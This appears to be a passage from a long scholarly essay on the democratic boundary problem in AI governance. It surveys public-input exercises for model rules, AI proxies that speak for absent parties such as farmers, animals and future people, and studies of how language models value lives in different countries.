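William Chan, a political theorist at Cambridge, defends a narrow answer in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026). He considers proposals to give the public an equal part in designing AI products, or in the committees that oversee a company's AI work. He examines four possible grounds for including people: the company's decisions affect them, they are subject to its authority, they share the solidarity Song thinks joint decisions need, or including them would produce better decisions. He concludes that outsiders can usually claim only the first. Employees can also claim the second and third, because they must follow their managers' orders or risk their jobs, and they share a culture and interests.

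Chan therefore thinks companies may reserve the final say for employees. Companies can still ask outsiders for advice, as they do when customers test an unfinished product, but he thinks demanding only this is hardly controversial.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich pointed out in 2023 that companies can sell AI systems anywhere, so "the society that lives under AI is the global society". Chan's argument is strongest on how a company should treat its own staff. Being subject to a manager gives an engineer a claim to a say over her working life, but it is a much weaker reason for her to decide how a model answers a question about abortion from someone in Kenya.

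Chan doesn't trust companies to govern themselves, either. Several large technology companies have laid off staff who worked on responsible AI, and he thinks workers need more power inside the firm to resist such decisions. He accepts that a democratic workplace might still unanimously back a harmful product, so he thinks a democratic state must be able to overrule it. For most of the best-known AI companies, that state is the United States. The Kenyan user would then depend on American voters, much as the farmers depend on the voters upstream.

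### One country's public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a constitution, a list of principles that its own employees had written. During this training, a model compares two possible answers and prefers the one that fits a principle better. The organisers wanted to replace the employees' list with one from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the exercise, explains that the field had no well-defined way to bring public input into a model's training.

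Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think, to vote on existing statements or add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 contributed statements and 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Anthropic chose a national sample as a manageable first step and acknowledged that it did not represent the world. It aimed to match American adults by age, gender, income and geography. But it admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because in trials other people had been confused and written off-topic statements. This was understandable, but it excluded the people who knew least about AI, who may have had as much at stake as anyone.

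Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only the statements that won enough support in both. This protects a minority from being outvoted. If 90 per cent of a group of 800 and 30 per cent of a group of 200 favoured a rule, it would have 78 per cent support overall but fail because most of the smaller group opposed it.

The same filter removed the deepest disagreements. Some participants wanted an AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and others wanted the reverse, but neither rule was kept. A model still has to respond somehow when the two conflict, so the choice was left to the company. Anthropic's researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them for training, and acknowledged that these steps were subjective.

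About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the employees' constitution. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially about disability. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

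Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle singles out Americans. Song's reasons for a bounded demos come closer, because Americans share institutions that let them pass laws about AI companies and remove politicians who fail to enforce those laws. But a thousand strangers who vote once on a website have few of those advantages.

### Users and non-users around the world

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population, and everyone had to be able to read English.

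The company wanted to compare their opinions with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts without reading the document, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying it. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences and another model might have read the Spec differently.

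OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility, without asking the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. It kept the final decision because participants had judged single answers, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might let someone run political manipulation on a huge scale. That is a good argument against adopting whatever people rank highest, but a longer process could have asked the participants to consider the same risk.

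In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was investing in more public feedback of this kind. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The opinions it collected in 2025 therefore concern an older version of the Spec.

Anthropic heard from many more people in December 2025, when its AI interviewer asked tens of thousands of Claude users about their hopes and fears. The participants represented 159 countries and 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Open-ended interviews about people's opinions and experiences are different from asking them to choose rules for Claude.

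Anthropic's interviewees all already used its product, and users differ from the general public. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes poll results from a workshop at Berkeley in which AI experts and Claude users were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a September 2026 poll thought AI was moving too fast. One of Anthropic's interviewees had lost a technical support job to an AI system, but a company that listens only to its users will hear from such people only if they are also users.

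Paying a random sample of people to take part only partly solves the problem. Dai notes that academic studies typically promise up to 10 dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that nobody knows exactly how this affects who takes part. Records of real conversations show what people do with an AI system, but not why or what happened afterwards. Letting anyone report a problem instead would probably favour people with the time and confidence to complain.

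Even a perfect sample may have little power. Ovadya and colleagues grade public processes by how much authority a company gives up. At level 0 the company decides alone, at level 1 it takes the results into account, and at level 3 it must follow them. At level 5 the public system also decides when and how to hold further processes. The 2023 exercise and OpenAI's both fit level 1. The levels measure how much power is transferred but not who is included, so a company could reach level 3 by holding a binding vote open only to its employees. Ovadya and colleagues separately ask whether a process represents the relevant population, but someone still has to decide which population is relevant.

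In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder. They would consult these people at every stage, starting with whether to build the system, and accept that some groups may deserve more weight than others. They think a democratic process, such as a deliberative council that takes expert advice, should also set the weights. But somebody has to choose that council, so the regress that Jennings described starts again.

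### When an AI's rules coerce people

An AI model doesn't pass laws, so it isn't obvious that anyone is subject to it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) offer a test based on whether users have practical alternatives. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. If she can use another assistant or walk to a butcher, she is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. If the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, the people who wrote its rules are coercing her through it.

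On this test, the all-subjected principle gives users a say only where an AI is hard to avoid. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a society can also prevent the coercion by ensuring that people can choose among AI systems with different rules. They doubt that a vote would always justify the coercion, because people who disagree deeply may agree only on a few minimal rules. Someone would then have to fill in the rest, and could coerce users by doing so.

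Being able to choose an assistant doesn't protect people from AI systems that others choose. A government may use a model to decide who receives a disability benefit, and a claimant cannot take her claim to another model. She has a strong case for a say under the all-subjected principle, and as a citizen she can press that case through ordinary elections. A clerk who loses his job to an AI system is affected by it but not subject to its rules, so only the all-affected principle supports giving him a say.

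The table compares what the two principles imply for the five possible groups.

| Who has a say | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Far too few | Suits the rules of their own workplace |
| One country's public | Too few, unless the effects stay in that country | Suits a model that the country's government imposes |
| Users worldwide | Leaves out non-users whom the model harms | Includes too many, since most can switch |
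| All living humans | Suits a system that affects everyone, if only living humans count | Suits a system that everyone must obey |
| All sentient beings | Follows if every sentient being has interests | Doubtful, since most animals cannot follow rules |

The two principles would differ much less for an AI that nobody could escape. Most proposals to consult all of humanity concern a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Such an AI might be able to impose its goals on the whole world.

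### All living humans

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligence should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Coherent" means that the AI would act only on wishes that would converge, so it would not simply impose one side's view where people would still disagree after long reflection.

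In the procedure Moret describes, the AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind, give the models more knowledge and more time to think, and work out what they would agree on. The Athenians voted to massacre the Mytilenians and regretted it by the next day. An AI following this proposal would try to predict that change of mind, and many later ones, before acting on the vote. No existing system can do anything like this reliably.

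Yudkowsky would include every living human and no one else. Moret reports several of his reasons:

- If people ought to care about animals, they would come to do so after enough reflection, so the AI would protect animals anyway.
- Animals' wishes differ so much from ours that including them might have results we would hate.
- People who build such a machine shouldn't be "jerks". Including animals directly would favour the humans who already care most about them over those who don't.
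- A rule that covers only existing humans is simpler.

He extends the point about jerks to powerless people, so programmers must not leave out people with no influence over the project, such as young children or those who have never heard of AI. His electorate is therefore far wider than that of any public input process so far. It still excludes future people, whose interests would count only as far as living people would care about them.

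### All sentient beings

Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of every being that can feel. He asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men. On reflection, men might want to treat women as equals, but no woman should have to rely on that if the builders could include her directly. Moret thinks the position of animals is at least as bad, and probably worse. Humans already confine and kill billions of them for what he regards as a trivial pleasure, which is evidence of what humans' extrapolated wishes might allow.

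He also worries about beings that don't yet exist. A civilisation run by a superintelligence might spread wildlife to other planets, or run vast simulations containing minds that suffer. Digital minds would be easier to neglect than humans, because they may be simple to copy, unable to resist and hard to recognise as suffering. Since a huge number of beings could suffer, he thinks even a small chance of this outcome is a very strong reason to include them. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

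The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2019 for basing AI on human preferences alone. First, people already care about animals' welfare, and a far-sighted AI would act on that concern more consistently than people do. Second, it would be hard to justify building a machine that gives more weight to animals' welfare than humans do.

Who is right depends on how far reflection would change people. Knowing more would correct false beliefs about how hens live, but a person may know exactly how they live and still prefer cheap eggs. About 37 per cent of Swiss voters supported the ban on factory farming without any extrapolation, so a majority after long reflection is plausible but not guaranteed. Moret has a good argument against Yudkowsky's confidence. If human reflection would protect animals fully, including them directly should change very little, so a large change would mean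 that human reflection alone would not have given their interests the same weight.

Russell's second point is harder to answer, because people would have to build the machine against the wishes of many others. Moret replies that calling this undemocratic assumes that only humans have a claim to representation. By the all-affected principle, animals have one too. A vote among humans can't settle that dispute, for the same reason that the upstream voters can't settle whether the farmers should vote.

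Including every sentient being makes aggregation much harder. By a common estimate, there are about 10 quintillion insects, more than a billion for each human. If insects can feel and every extrapolated wish counts equally, humans would have almost no influence over the result. If a human counts for more, someone has to choose the weight, and that choice would affect the result more than anything people said in a survey.

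Another difficulty is that predators want to kill other animals. Moret answers that the prey's wishes would weigh against the predators', and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being has.

Moret proposes that an AI follow the wishes of those who exist when it makes a choice, and include new beings as soon as they exist. If the AI instead had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create 100 billion simple minds that want only for a lamp to stay lit, then switch on the lamp. Those minds would outvote 8 billion people. Under Moret's rule, the beings who already exist would refuse to create them.

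The rule stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but it doesn't stop a company from creating the minds before anyone switches on the AI. It also gives future beings a voice only after the decisions that shaped their world have been made. By then, an AI could end suffering that had already started, but it could not undo an extinction.

Moret doubts that anyone should try his version in practice. An AI that meant to look after digital minds might create huge numbers of them and misjudge what they feel. That could be worse than an AI that never valued them. A programming error might also make it pursue the opposite of its goal. And people who want a human-only version might react so strongly against his that animals end up worse off.

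### AI systems as voters

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg ask when an AI system could itself be a member of the demos. On their account, the all-affected principle requires a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. A thermostat doesn't qualify just because a tax on electricity affects it, since nothing matters to it. The all-subjected principle requires an agent that can take a law as a reason to act, so it is not enough that a law applies to the system. The two principles could therefore admit different machines, since a system that suffered but couldn't understand laws might qualify under the first, while one that followed laws intelligently but felt nothing might qualify under the second.

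If some AI systems did qualify for a vote, they may be able to copy themselves quickly, as Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have pointed out. In a city with 900,000 human voters and one program with a million copies, the copies would win by 100,000 votes if every human voted no and every copy voted yes. Weighting votes by stakes wouldn't help the humans, because each copy could have as much at stake as a person.

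The city could give the program one vote no matter how many copies it has. That seems fair when the copies are first made, because they are identical. After ten years of separate work, they might have different memories and disagree with one another, as human twins do, and a single vote would no longer represent them.

Alternatively, each copy could inherit an equal share of the original's vote. A program that copied itself a million times would then have no more influence than before, but each copy would have almost none, though it might be as much a person as its neighbours. Human children don't have to share their parents' votes. The city could instead limit copying through permits, but the number of AI voters would then be a political decision, and whoever issued the permits could enlarge the electorate before a close election.

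Whoever trains an AI may also determine its preferences. If each copy had a vote, a company with a million copies trained to support it would in effect have a million votes.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The copying example supports his concern, because a company could blame a harmful result on voters it had made. His warning leaves open whether an AI system could ever suffer. A legislature that came to believe some could suffer could protect them without giving them a vote, as most countries do for animals through cruelty laws.

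## Whether AI systems can speak for absent parties

An AI system can take part in a decision by speaking for someone who isn't there, even if it has no interests of its own. The parliament upstream of the dam might use one to speak for the farmers, another for the salmon and a third for the people of 2090. Several research groups have recently built such proxies, mostly for trial discussions with little at stake.

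Most of these systems start with a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The operator writes a prompt describing the absent party and often adds records such as survey answers, interviews or scientific reports. The model receives a transcript of the debate and produces a comment, an argument or a ranking of the options. For the farmers, the records might be crop yields and 200 interviews, and the output might be an objection that a clerk reads aloud or a vote that the parliament counts.

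Somebody also has to decide which absent parties get a proxy. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for policymakers that begins by listing the people a policy affects. The user can supply the list or let the model propose one. They warn that later stages cannot recover a voice missing from the list. If the list for the dam includes farmers and the electricity company but no fishers, nobody in the debate will be assigned to defend the fishery.

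### Trials with people in the room

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried their tool at a three-day student assembly on making a university campus greener. The 19 delegates were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and no staff took part. They spent half an hour in groups of four or five, drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed the discussion. The tool then generated three personas of people the assembly's decisions might affect, each with an occupation, income, political leanings and life story. Facilitators spent the next half hour going through the personas and their objections with the delegates.

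One persona, a local business owner, objected that the students were overlooking the cost to firms like theirs. Two of the questions delegates later recommended for the panel were about small businesses. In a survey, delegates agreed most strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives. They were less impressed by the questions it wrote, which some found too general. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no comparison group.

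One delegate feared that such a tool could stifle diverse voices "by acting as a poor substitute" for them. This worry is especially apt here because the tool often invented members of the university's facilities staff, who worked on the same campus and were easy to find. The evaluation relied on the delegates and facilitators, so it can't show whether the staff would have recognised their own concerns in what the tool said.

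In Delft, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used personas with more evidence behind them, built from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. In their study, *Consensus or Diversity?*, sixteen students discussed two climate policies in online groups of four. In one session, an AI system interrupted every few minutes with arguments from a group that nobody present represented. In the other, it summarised the common ground. Discussion among like-minded people tends to push them further in the direction they already lean. Fewer students moved that way when the AI raised missing arguments, but no more of them moved in the opposite direction, and 16 students are too few to show much. The experiment measured the effect on listeners, not whether the personas were accurate.

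Habermolt goes further, because its AI agents produce the result themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes and analyses this public website, where agents deliberate for living people who lack the time. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements the group might adopt. The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that another model rates most likely to have misrepresented them.

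By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, and those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may have unusual views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a model with little information about its user's view of a topic seems to give a standard answer.

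Habermolt is also a relatively easy case, since its users are alive, chose their agents and can correct them. A koala can't choose or correct an agent that speaks for it. For *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists and used what they learned to write a prompt for an AI koala that answered spoken questions about bushfires. Fifteen researchers who study how people use computers tried it in three groups, then watched a version with a virtual body.

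Workshop participants found the AI koala's American accent distracting and its manner more like a teacher's than an advocate's. Some doubted that one koala could speak for many animals and species. Others asked where its knowledge came from and how anyone could check it, and some thought a ranger might be a better spokesperson. Nobody in the workshop was planning for a real fire, so the study is better evidence of what designers worry about than of whether an AI koala would help koalas.

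### Comparing proxies with real people

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner 2026) compares groups of AI agents with human citizens' assemblies. It uses an index that political scientists developed for real assemblies, whose members rate a set of arguments and rank a set of policies. Each pair of members gets one number for how closely they agree about the arguments and another for how closely they agree about the policies, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two numbers. If two people's agreement is 0.8 on the arguments and 0.7 on the policies, they score 0.8, because their reasons fit their choices. If it is 0.8 and 0.3, they score 0. Members who disagree about everything can still score well if they disagree about the policies as much as about the arguments. Successful human assemblies raise the score.

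The study covers 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, across 12 topics from real assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A third of the runs had no discussion, to show how much the answers varied without it. In a pilot of 60 debates, each agent received a persona based on a cluster of real participants' answers.

| | Human groups | AI groups | AI groups with personas |
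|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 | not reported |
| Spread of opinions at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
| Gain in the index after discussion | 0.099 | 0.029 | −0.058 (not significant) |

The AI agents were as courteous as people and gave reasons about as well, but their opinions initially covered a third of the human range, and they gained much less from discussion. On some contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform, the gain was negative. Giving the agents personas widened their range of opinion beyond that of real participants but produced no gain. This fits Fulay and Roy's worry that models tend to caricature the groups they imitate.

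Flechtner concludes that models can support human reasoning but shouldn't count as participants. He says projects that use AI to represent missing people assume an ability the evidence doesn't support. This objection is stronger against Habermolt, where the agents' rankings decide the outcome, than against the student assembly, where people decided what to do with each suggestion. The index also measures something narrower than how faithfully a proxy represents people, since a proxy might reason badly in a group and still report correctly that the farmers need the most water in August.

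A more direct check is to ask a model to answer as people from a particular country would, then compare its answers with theirs. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this with five models, 15 countries and 180 survey questions. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and real people's answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. Automatically tuning the prompt reduced this to about twice the gap between countries. So a person from Brazil or Turkey would have been a better stand-in for a Nigerian than a model playing one.

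Newer models have a similar problem. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers from three of them with World Values Survey data from ten countries. The models gave more individualist advice on personal dilemmas than the survey answers would suggest, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan their advice was less individualist than the survey would suggest, because they reproduced traditional stereotypes. An AI proxy with an individualist bias might demand a cash payment for each farming household when the village would rather keep its shared canal.

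### How models value lives in different countries

An AI proxy that bargains for absent parties must weigh one harm against another, so any preferences in the underlying model could affect whom it serves well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. For each country, they fitted a curve, U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and U is how strongly the model favours saving them.

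Two outcomes count as equal when they have the same U. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then one Japanese life has the same U as about 10 American lives, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Because of the logarithm, a modest difference in b produces a large ratio between lives.

"Utility Engineering" found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. If these findings are right, a proxy built on such a model might press one people's claims harder than another's, even if no one intended it.

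Khan and colleagues suspected that the format had produced the unequal values, because it gave the models no way to rate the lives equally. When they gave GPT-4o a scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, the unequal values returned. This is good evidence that the model doesn't endorse the ranking when it has a neutral option, but weaker evidence that the ranking is harmless, since an AI system that allocates scarce medicine may not have one.

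Newer tests cast more doubt on the exact figures than on whether models lean at all. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, sometimes as bare questions and sometimes as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The median shift in the exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. If a model's choices in one task implied that one life was worth two elsewhere, its choices in another might imply that it was worth nearly five. With a equal to 1, a change of 0.9 in b is enough to produce this shift.

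Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the 2025 study and wrote better and worse versions of each. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after the outcome improves. In the strictest test, a model passed only if no improvement lowered its chance of choosing the outcome. The pass rate ranged from 25 per cent for the smallest version of GPT-5.4 without reasoning to 74 per cent for a mid-sized version with reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rate more than size did. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studied models' actual choices between tasks, confirmed the earlier finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences. A model's choices can be consistent within one set of questions and still become inconsistent when someone improves an option.

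Not every difference between countries is a bias. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models propose different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, but points out that wages and living costs differ as well. A proxy seeking compensation for the farmers would have to decide whether to base it on local incomes or upstream prices. The farmers would have their own view on which to use, since upstream prices might give a sum several times larger.

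### Tests of how models treat animals

AnimalHarmBench, introduced in 2025, tests whether a model's answers make harm to animals more likely. It has 4,350 questions, according to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*. Of these, 1,850 came from animal forums on Reddit, and the rest combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 question templates. Three AI models judged the answers. Models gave the most protective answers about popular animals such as elephants and dolphins, and showed less concern for shrimps, sardines and rodents. The most harmful answers were about invertebrates such as silkworms. Asking whether it was "okay" to experiment on an animal produced more harmful answers than asking whether it was "problematic".

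An AI proxy would probably advocate most weakly for the animals that the fewest people care about. The benchmark can't measure how weak that advocacy would be, because its three judges were also among the models tested and there is no agreed definition of harm to animals.

Later benchmarks test reasoning more closely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes ANIMA, which uses 26 questions to grade a model's reasoning about animal welfare on 13 ethical dimensions. Tests with SpeciesismBench showed that models recognise but rarely condemn statements that discount animals because of their species. MANTA tests whether a model keeps its position through three rounds of pressure. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that all of these benchmarks grade text and don't show what a model does when it can act, so it tests AI agents with tools. *HarvestBench*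 (2026) similarly measures whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals.

The people who write a model's training material can also change its stance. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a very small model on pairs of passages about animal welfare, each pair differing in one feature of style. Nine of ten features changed the model's later answers. Vivid description and cautious wording both made the answers show less concern for animals. The paper presents these results as writing advice for animal advocates, but the meat industry could use them too.

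### Why some proxies are easier to check

A foreigner can read what a proxy has said and dispute it. The farmers could mark up a transcript line by line, and any disagreement among them would show the parliament that one proxy is not enough.

Animals can't check what an AI proxy says on their behalf, but their behaviour and bodies provide some evidence. Hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest, and injuries and stress hormones show some of what a crowded shed does to them. Such evidence can refute a proxy that says hens don't care about nests, but it helps much less with trade-offs. For example, a firebreak might destroy a tenth of a koala population's trees to protect the rest, and no measurement of a koala will show whether it would accept that.

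People who will be born in 2090 cannot be observed, but a partial substitute is to test the method on the past. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues do something similar with policy debates. They limit their tool to information from before a debate ended and check whether it reproduces the outcome. Similarly, a model could speak for the people of 2026 using only what was known in 1962, and living people could grade it. Most models have already learned from text written since 1962, so the test would need one trained only on older text. Even a good result would show only that the method had worked for one period. The decision itself may also shape what future people want, since those who grow up sailing on the reservoir may be fond of it.

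### Whether a proxy is better than an empty chair

The best argument for AI proxies is that they can attend decisions that nobody else will. An AI system could comment, at very little cost, on every plan from the dozens of public bodies that the Welsh commissioner advises, and could draw on more hydrology, farm surveys and foreign newspapers than a small staff could read. At the student assembly, half an hour with the tool was enough to show delegates the costs to small businesses.

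The people an AI proxy speaks for usually haven't authorised it, and human trustees have the same problem. But a human trustee is a known person with a reputation, and replacing one is a public event, whereas an operator can rewrite an AI proxy's prompt in a minute without telling anyone. One prompt might describe the farmers as people who want fair compensation, and another as people who want to keep their river. Both would be true of some farmers, but a proxy given the first prompt would start by accepting the dam.

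A proxy may also make real consultation less likely. A minister who has listened briefly to an AI speaking for farmers can announce that the government has heard farmers' concerns. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating their tool's output as a consultation with the population, but a government in a hurry has an incentive to ignore that warning.

These objections are strongest for foreigners, because the parliament could ask them directly. Surveying a thousand farmers costs very little compared with building a dam. An AI proxy might still help by suggesting whom to invite, or by raising a point at short notice that a delegate could confirm later. Animals and future people need a spokesperson more, but it is harder to check how well a proxy represents them. For them, an AI system seems most useful as a researcher for a human trustee, who can be questioned about the system's claims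 and dismissed for repeating false ones.

### What would show that a proxy serves its party

Low and colleagues cite a standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an agent is faithful if it leads the group to the same collective outcome as its human would have. This standard is too lenient when the agent represents a small minority. If the parliament approves the dam by 120 votes to 80 and the farmers' proxy has one vote, the outcome is the same however the proxy votes, so the proxy always counts as faithful.

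A better test would compare the proxy's answers with those of farmers whose interviews it had never seen. Researchers could interview 1,000 farmers, build the proxy from 800 of the interviews and set the other 200 aside. They would then give the proxy and those 200 farmers the same new choices, including some that force a trade-off, such as less water in return for cheap electricity. The proxy should predict the farmers' answers better than a person from the upstream country could, and better than a simple summary of an existing survey.

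A single AI proxy can't represent a divided group. If 70 per cent of farmers would refuse the electricity deal, a proxy that always refuses is right about them and wrong about the other 30 per cent. A hundred proxies that split 70 to 30 would match the spread of opinion, but if they were assigned to farmers at random, they would agree with their own farmers only 58 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The parliament would still learn more from the hundred proxies, because they would show how divided the farmers are. Researchers should therefore report both how well proxies match individuals and how well they match the spread of opinion.

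A proxy that reports the farmers' wishes perfectly may still argue for them badly. To test this, the researchers could randomly assign committees to hold the same debate with the proxy, with an elected farmer or with neither. The proxy serves the farmers if they prefer the decisions made with it to those made with neither. It is a reasonable substitute for a delegate only if they also find its committees' decisions about as good as those made with the elected farmer. Someone other than the government that wants the dam should run the trial.

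To test AI proxies for animals such as hens, a poultry farmer and a welfare campaigner could each write a prompt for one proxy, and both proxies would receive the same scientific records. If their recommendations differed widely, they would reflect the prompt writers' views rather than the hens' interests. The proxies could also predict the results of experiments that scientists had not yet run, such as how hard hens will work for more light. Accurate predictions would justify trusting a proxy on similar questions, but not on how to weigh a hen's comfort against the price of eggs.

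A proxy for the people of 2090 could be tested with two prompt writers, and experts could check its facts. Neither check would show that those people would agree with the proxy. Members of the parliament could still read in its output that the reservoir will fill with silt in 80 years, and ask an engineer whether that is true.

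## What an AI should do when a fair vote harms outsiders

Suppose the upstream country's water ministry asks an AI system to plan the dam after voters approve it in a referendum. The voters decided only whether to build it, not how fast to fill the reservoir, how much water to release in August or what to tell parliament about the farms downstream. Most of the AI's work therefore concerns questions nobody has voted on.

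Say the river carries 10 cubic kilometres of water a year, the reservoir holds 20 and the farms need 6 a year. If the ministry fills the reservoir in four years, it holds back 5 a year and leaves the farmers with a sixth less than they need. If it takes five years, it holds back 4 a year and leaves them just enough, except in a dry year. Egypt and Ethiopia spent years arguing about how fast to fill a reservoir on the Nile.

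### What the five views imply for the planner

On Song's and Miller's accounts, the right people voted and the ministry answers to them, so the AI should plan the dam. But Miller also thinks decision-makers owe the farmers due consideration, so the plan should include the farmers' losses for ministers to consider.

People who accept the all-affected principle think that the wrong electorate voted and that the 60 per cent therefore had no authority to take the farmers' water. It doesn't follow that a planning AI may act as if the farmers had voted. Arrhenius uses the principle to judge arrangements, not to make decisions. The AI could report that the farmers have a claim to a say. It could also report the cost of compensating them, since compensation was Goodin's fallback. Only the two governments could hold a joint vote.

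Under the all-subjected principle the vote stands, because the farmers aren't subject to upstream law. But other people who had no vote may be subject to it. If 3,000 foreign residents live in the valley that the reservoir will flood, the state will order them out of their homes. On this view they have a stronger complaint than the 2 million people downstream, and a planner that looked for outsiders only across the border would miss them.

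Defenders of rights would say that the vote authorised a dam, but not every possible dam. A version that leaves villages without drinking water in August may be something no majority can choose, like returning refugees to persecution. If so, the AI should mark that version as ruled out, even if it is the cheapest.

People who want outsiders to have representatives would ask whether anyone has spoken for the farmers, the salmon and the people of 2090. The AI's timetable should leave time for a hearing before the ministry does anything hard to undo. An AI proxy that the ministry set up itself would be a poor substitute for that hearing.

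All five views give the AI reason to state the downstream harm plainly. The all-subjected principle gives the weakest reason, because it covers only who has a say, so any duty to consider outsiders must come from other principles. Even a minister who cares nothing for foreigners needs to know the size of the harm, because the neighbouring state may sue or retaliate.

A report can hide the harm even if everything in it is true. If the dam earns the upstream country 900 million dollars and costs the farms 400 million, it is accurate to report a "net benefit to the basin" of 500 million, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure that one side lost money.

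The views differ on what the AI should do if the minister reads an honest report and still orders the four-year filling. Song would have the AI carry out the order, and so would most defenders of the all-subjected principle. For a defender of rights, the answer depends on whether losing a sixth of the water violates a right. A defender of representation would want to know whether the farmers had a chance to respond to this particular plan. Someone who accepts the all-affected principle thinks the order lacks proper authority, but still has to decide whether a planning tool is the right place to resist it.

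### What the developers' documents provide

Two values in OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, are relevant to the farmers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". As OpenAI describes them, neither value is limited to the user or to people within one country.

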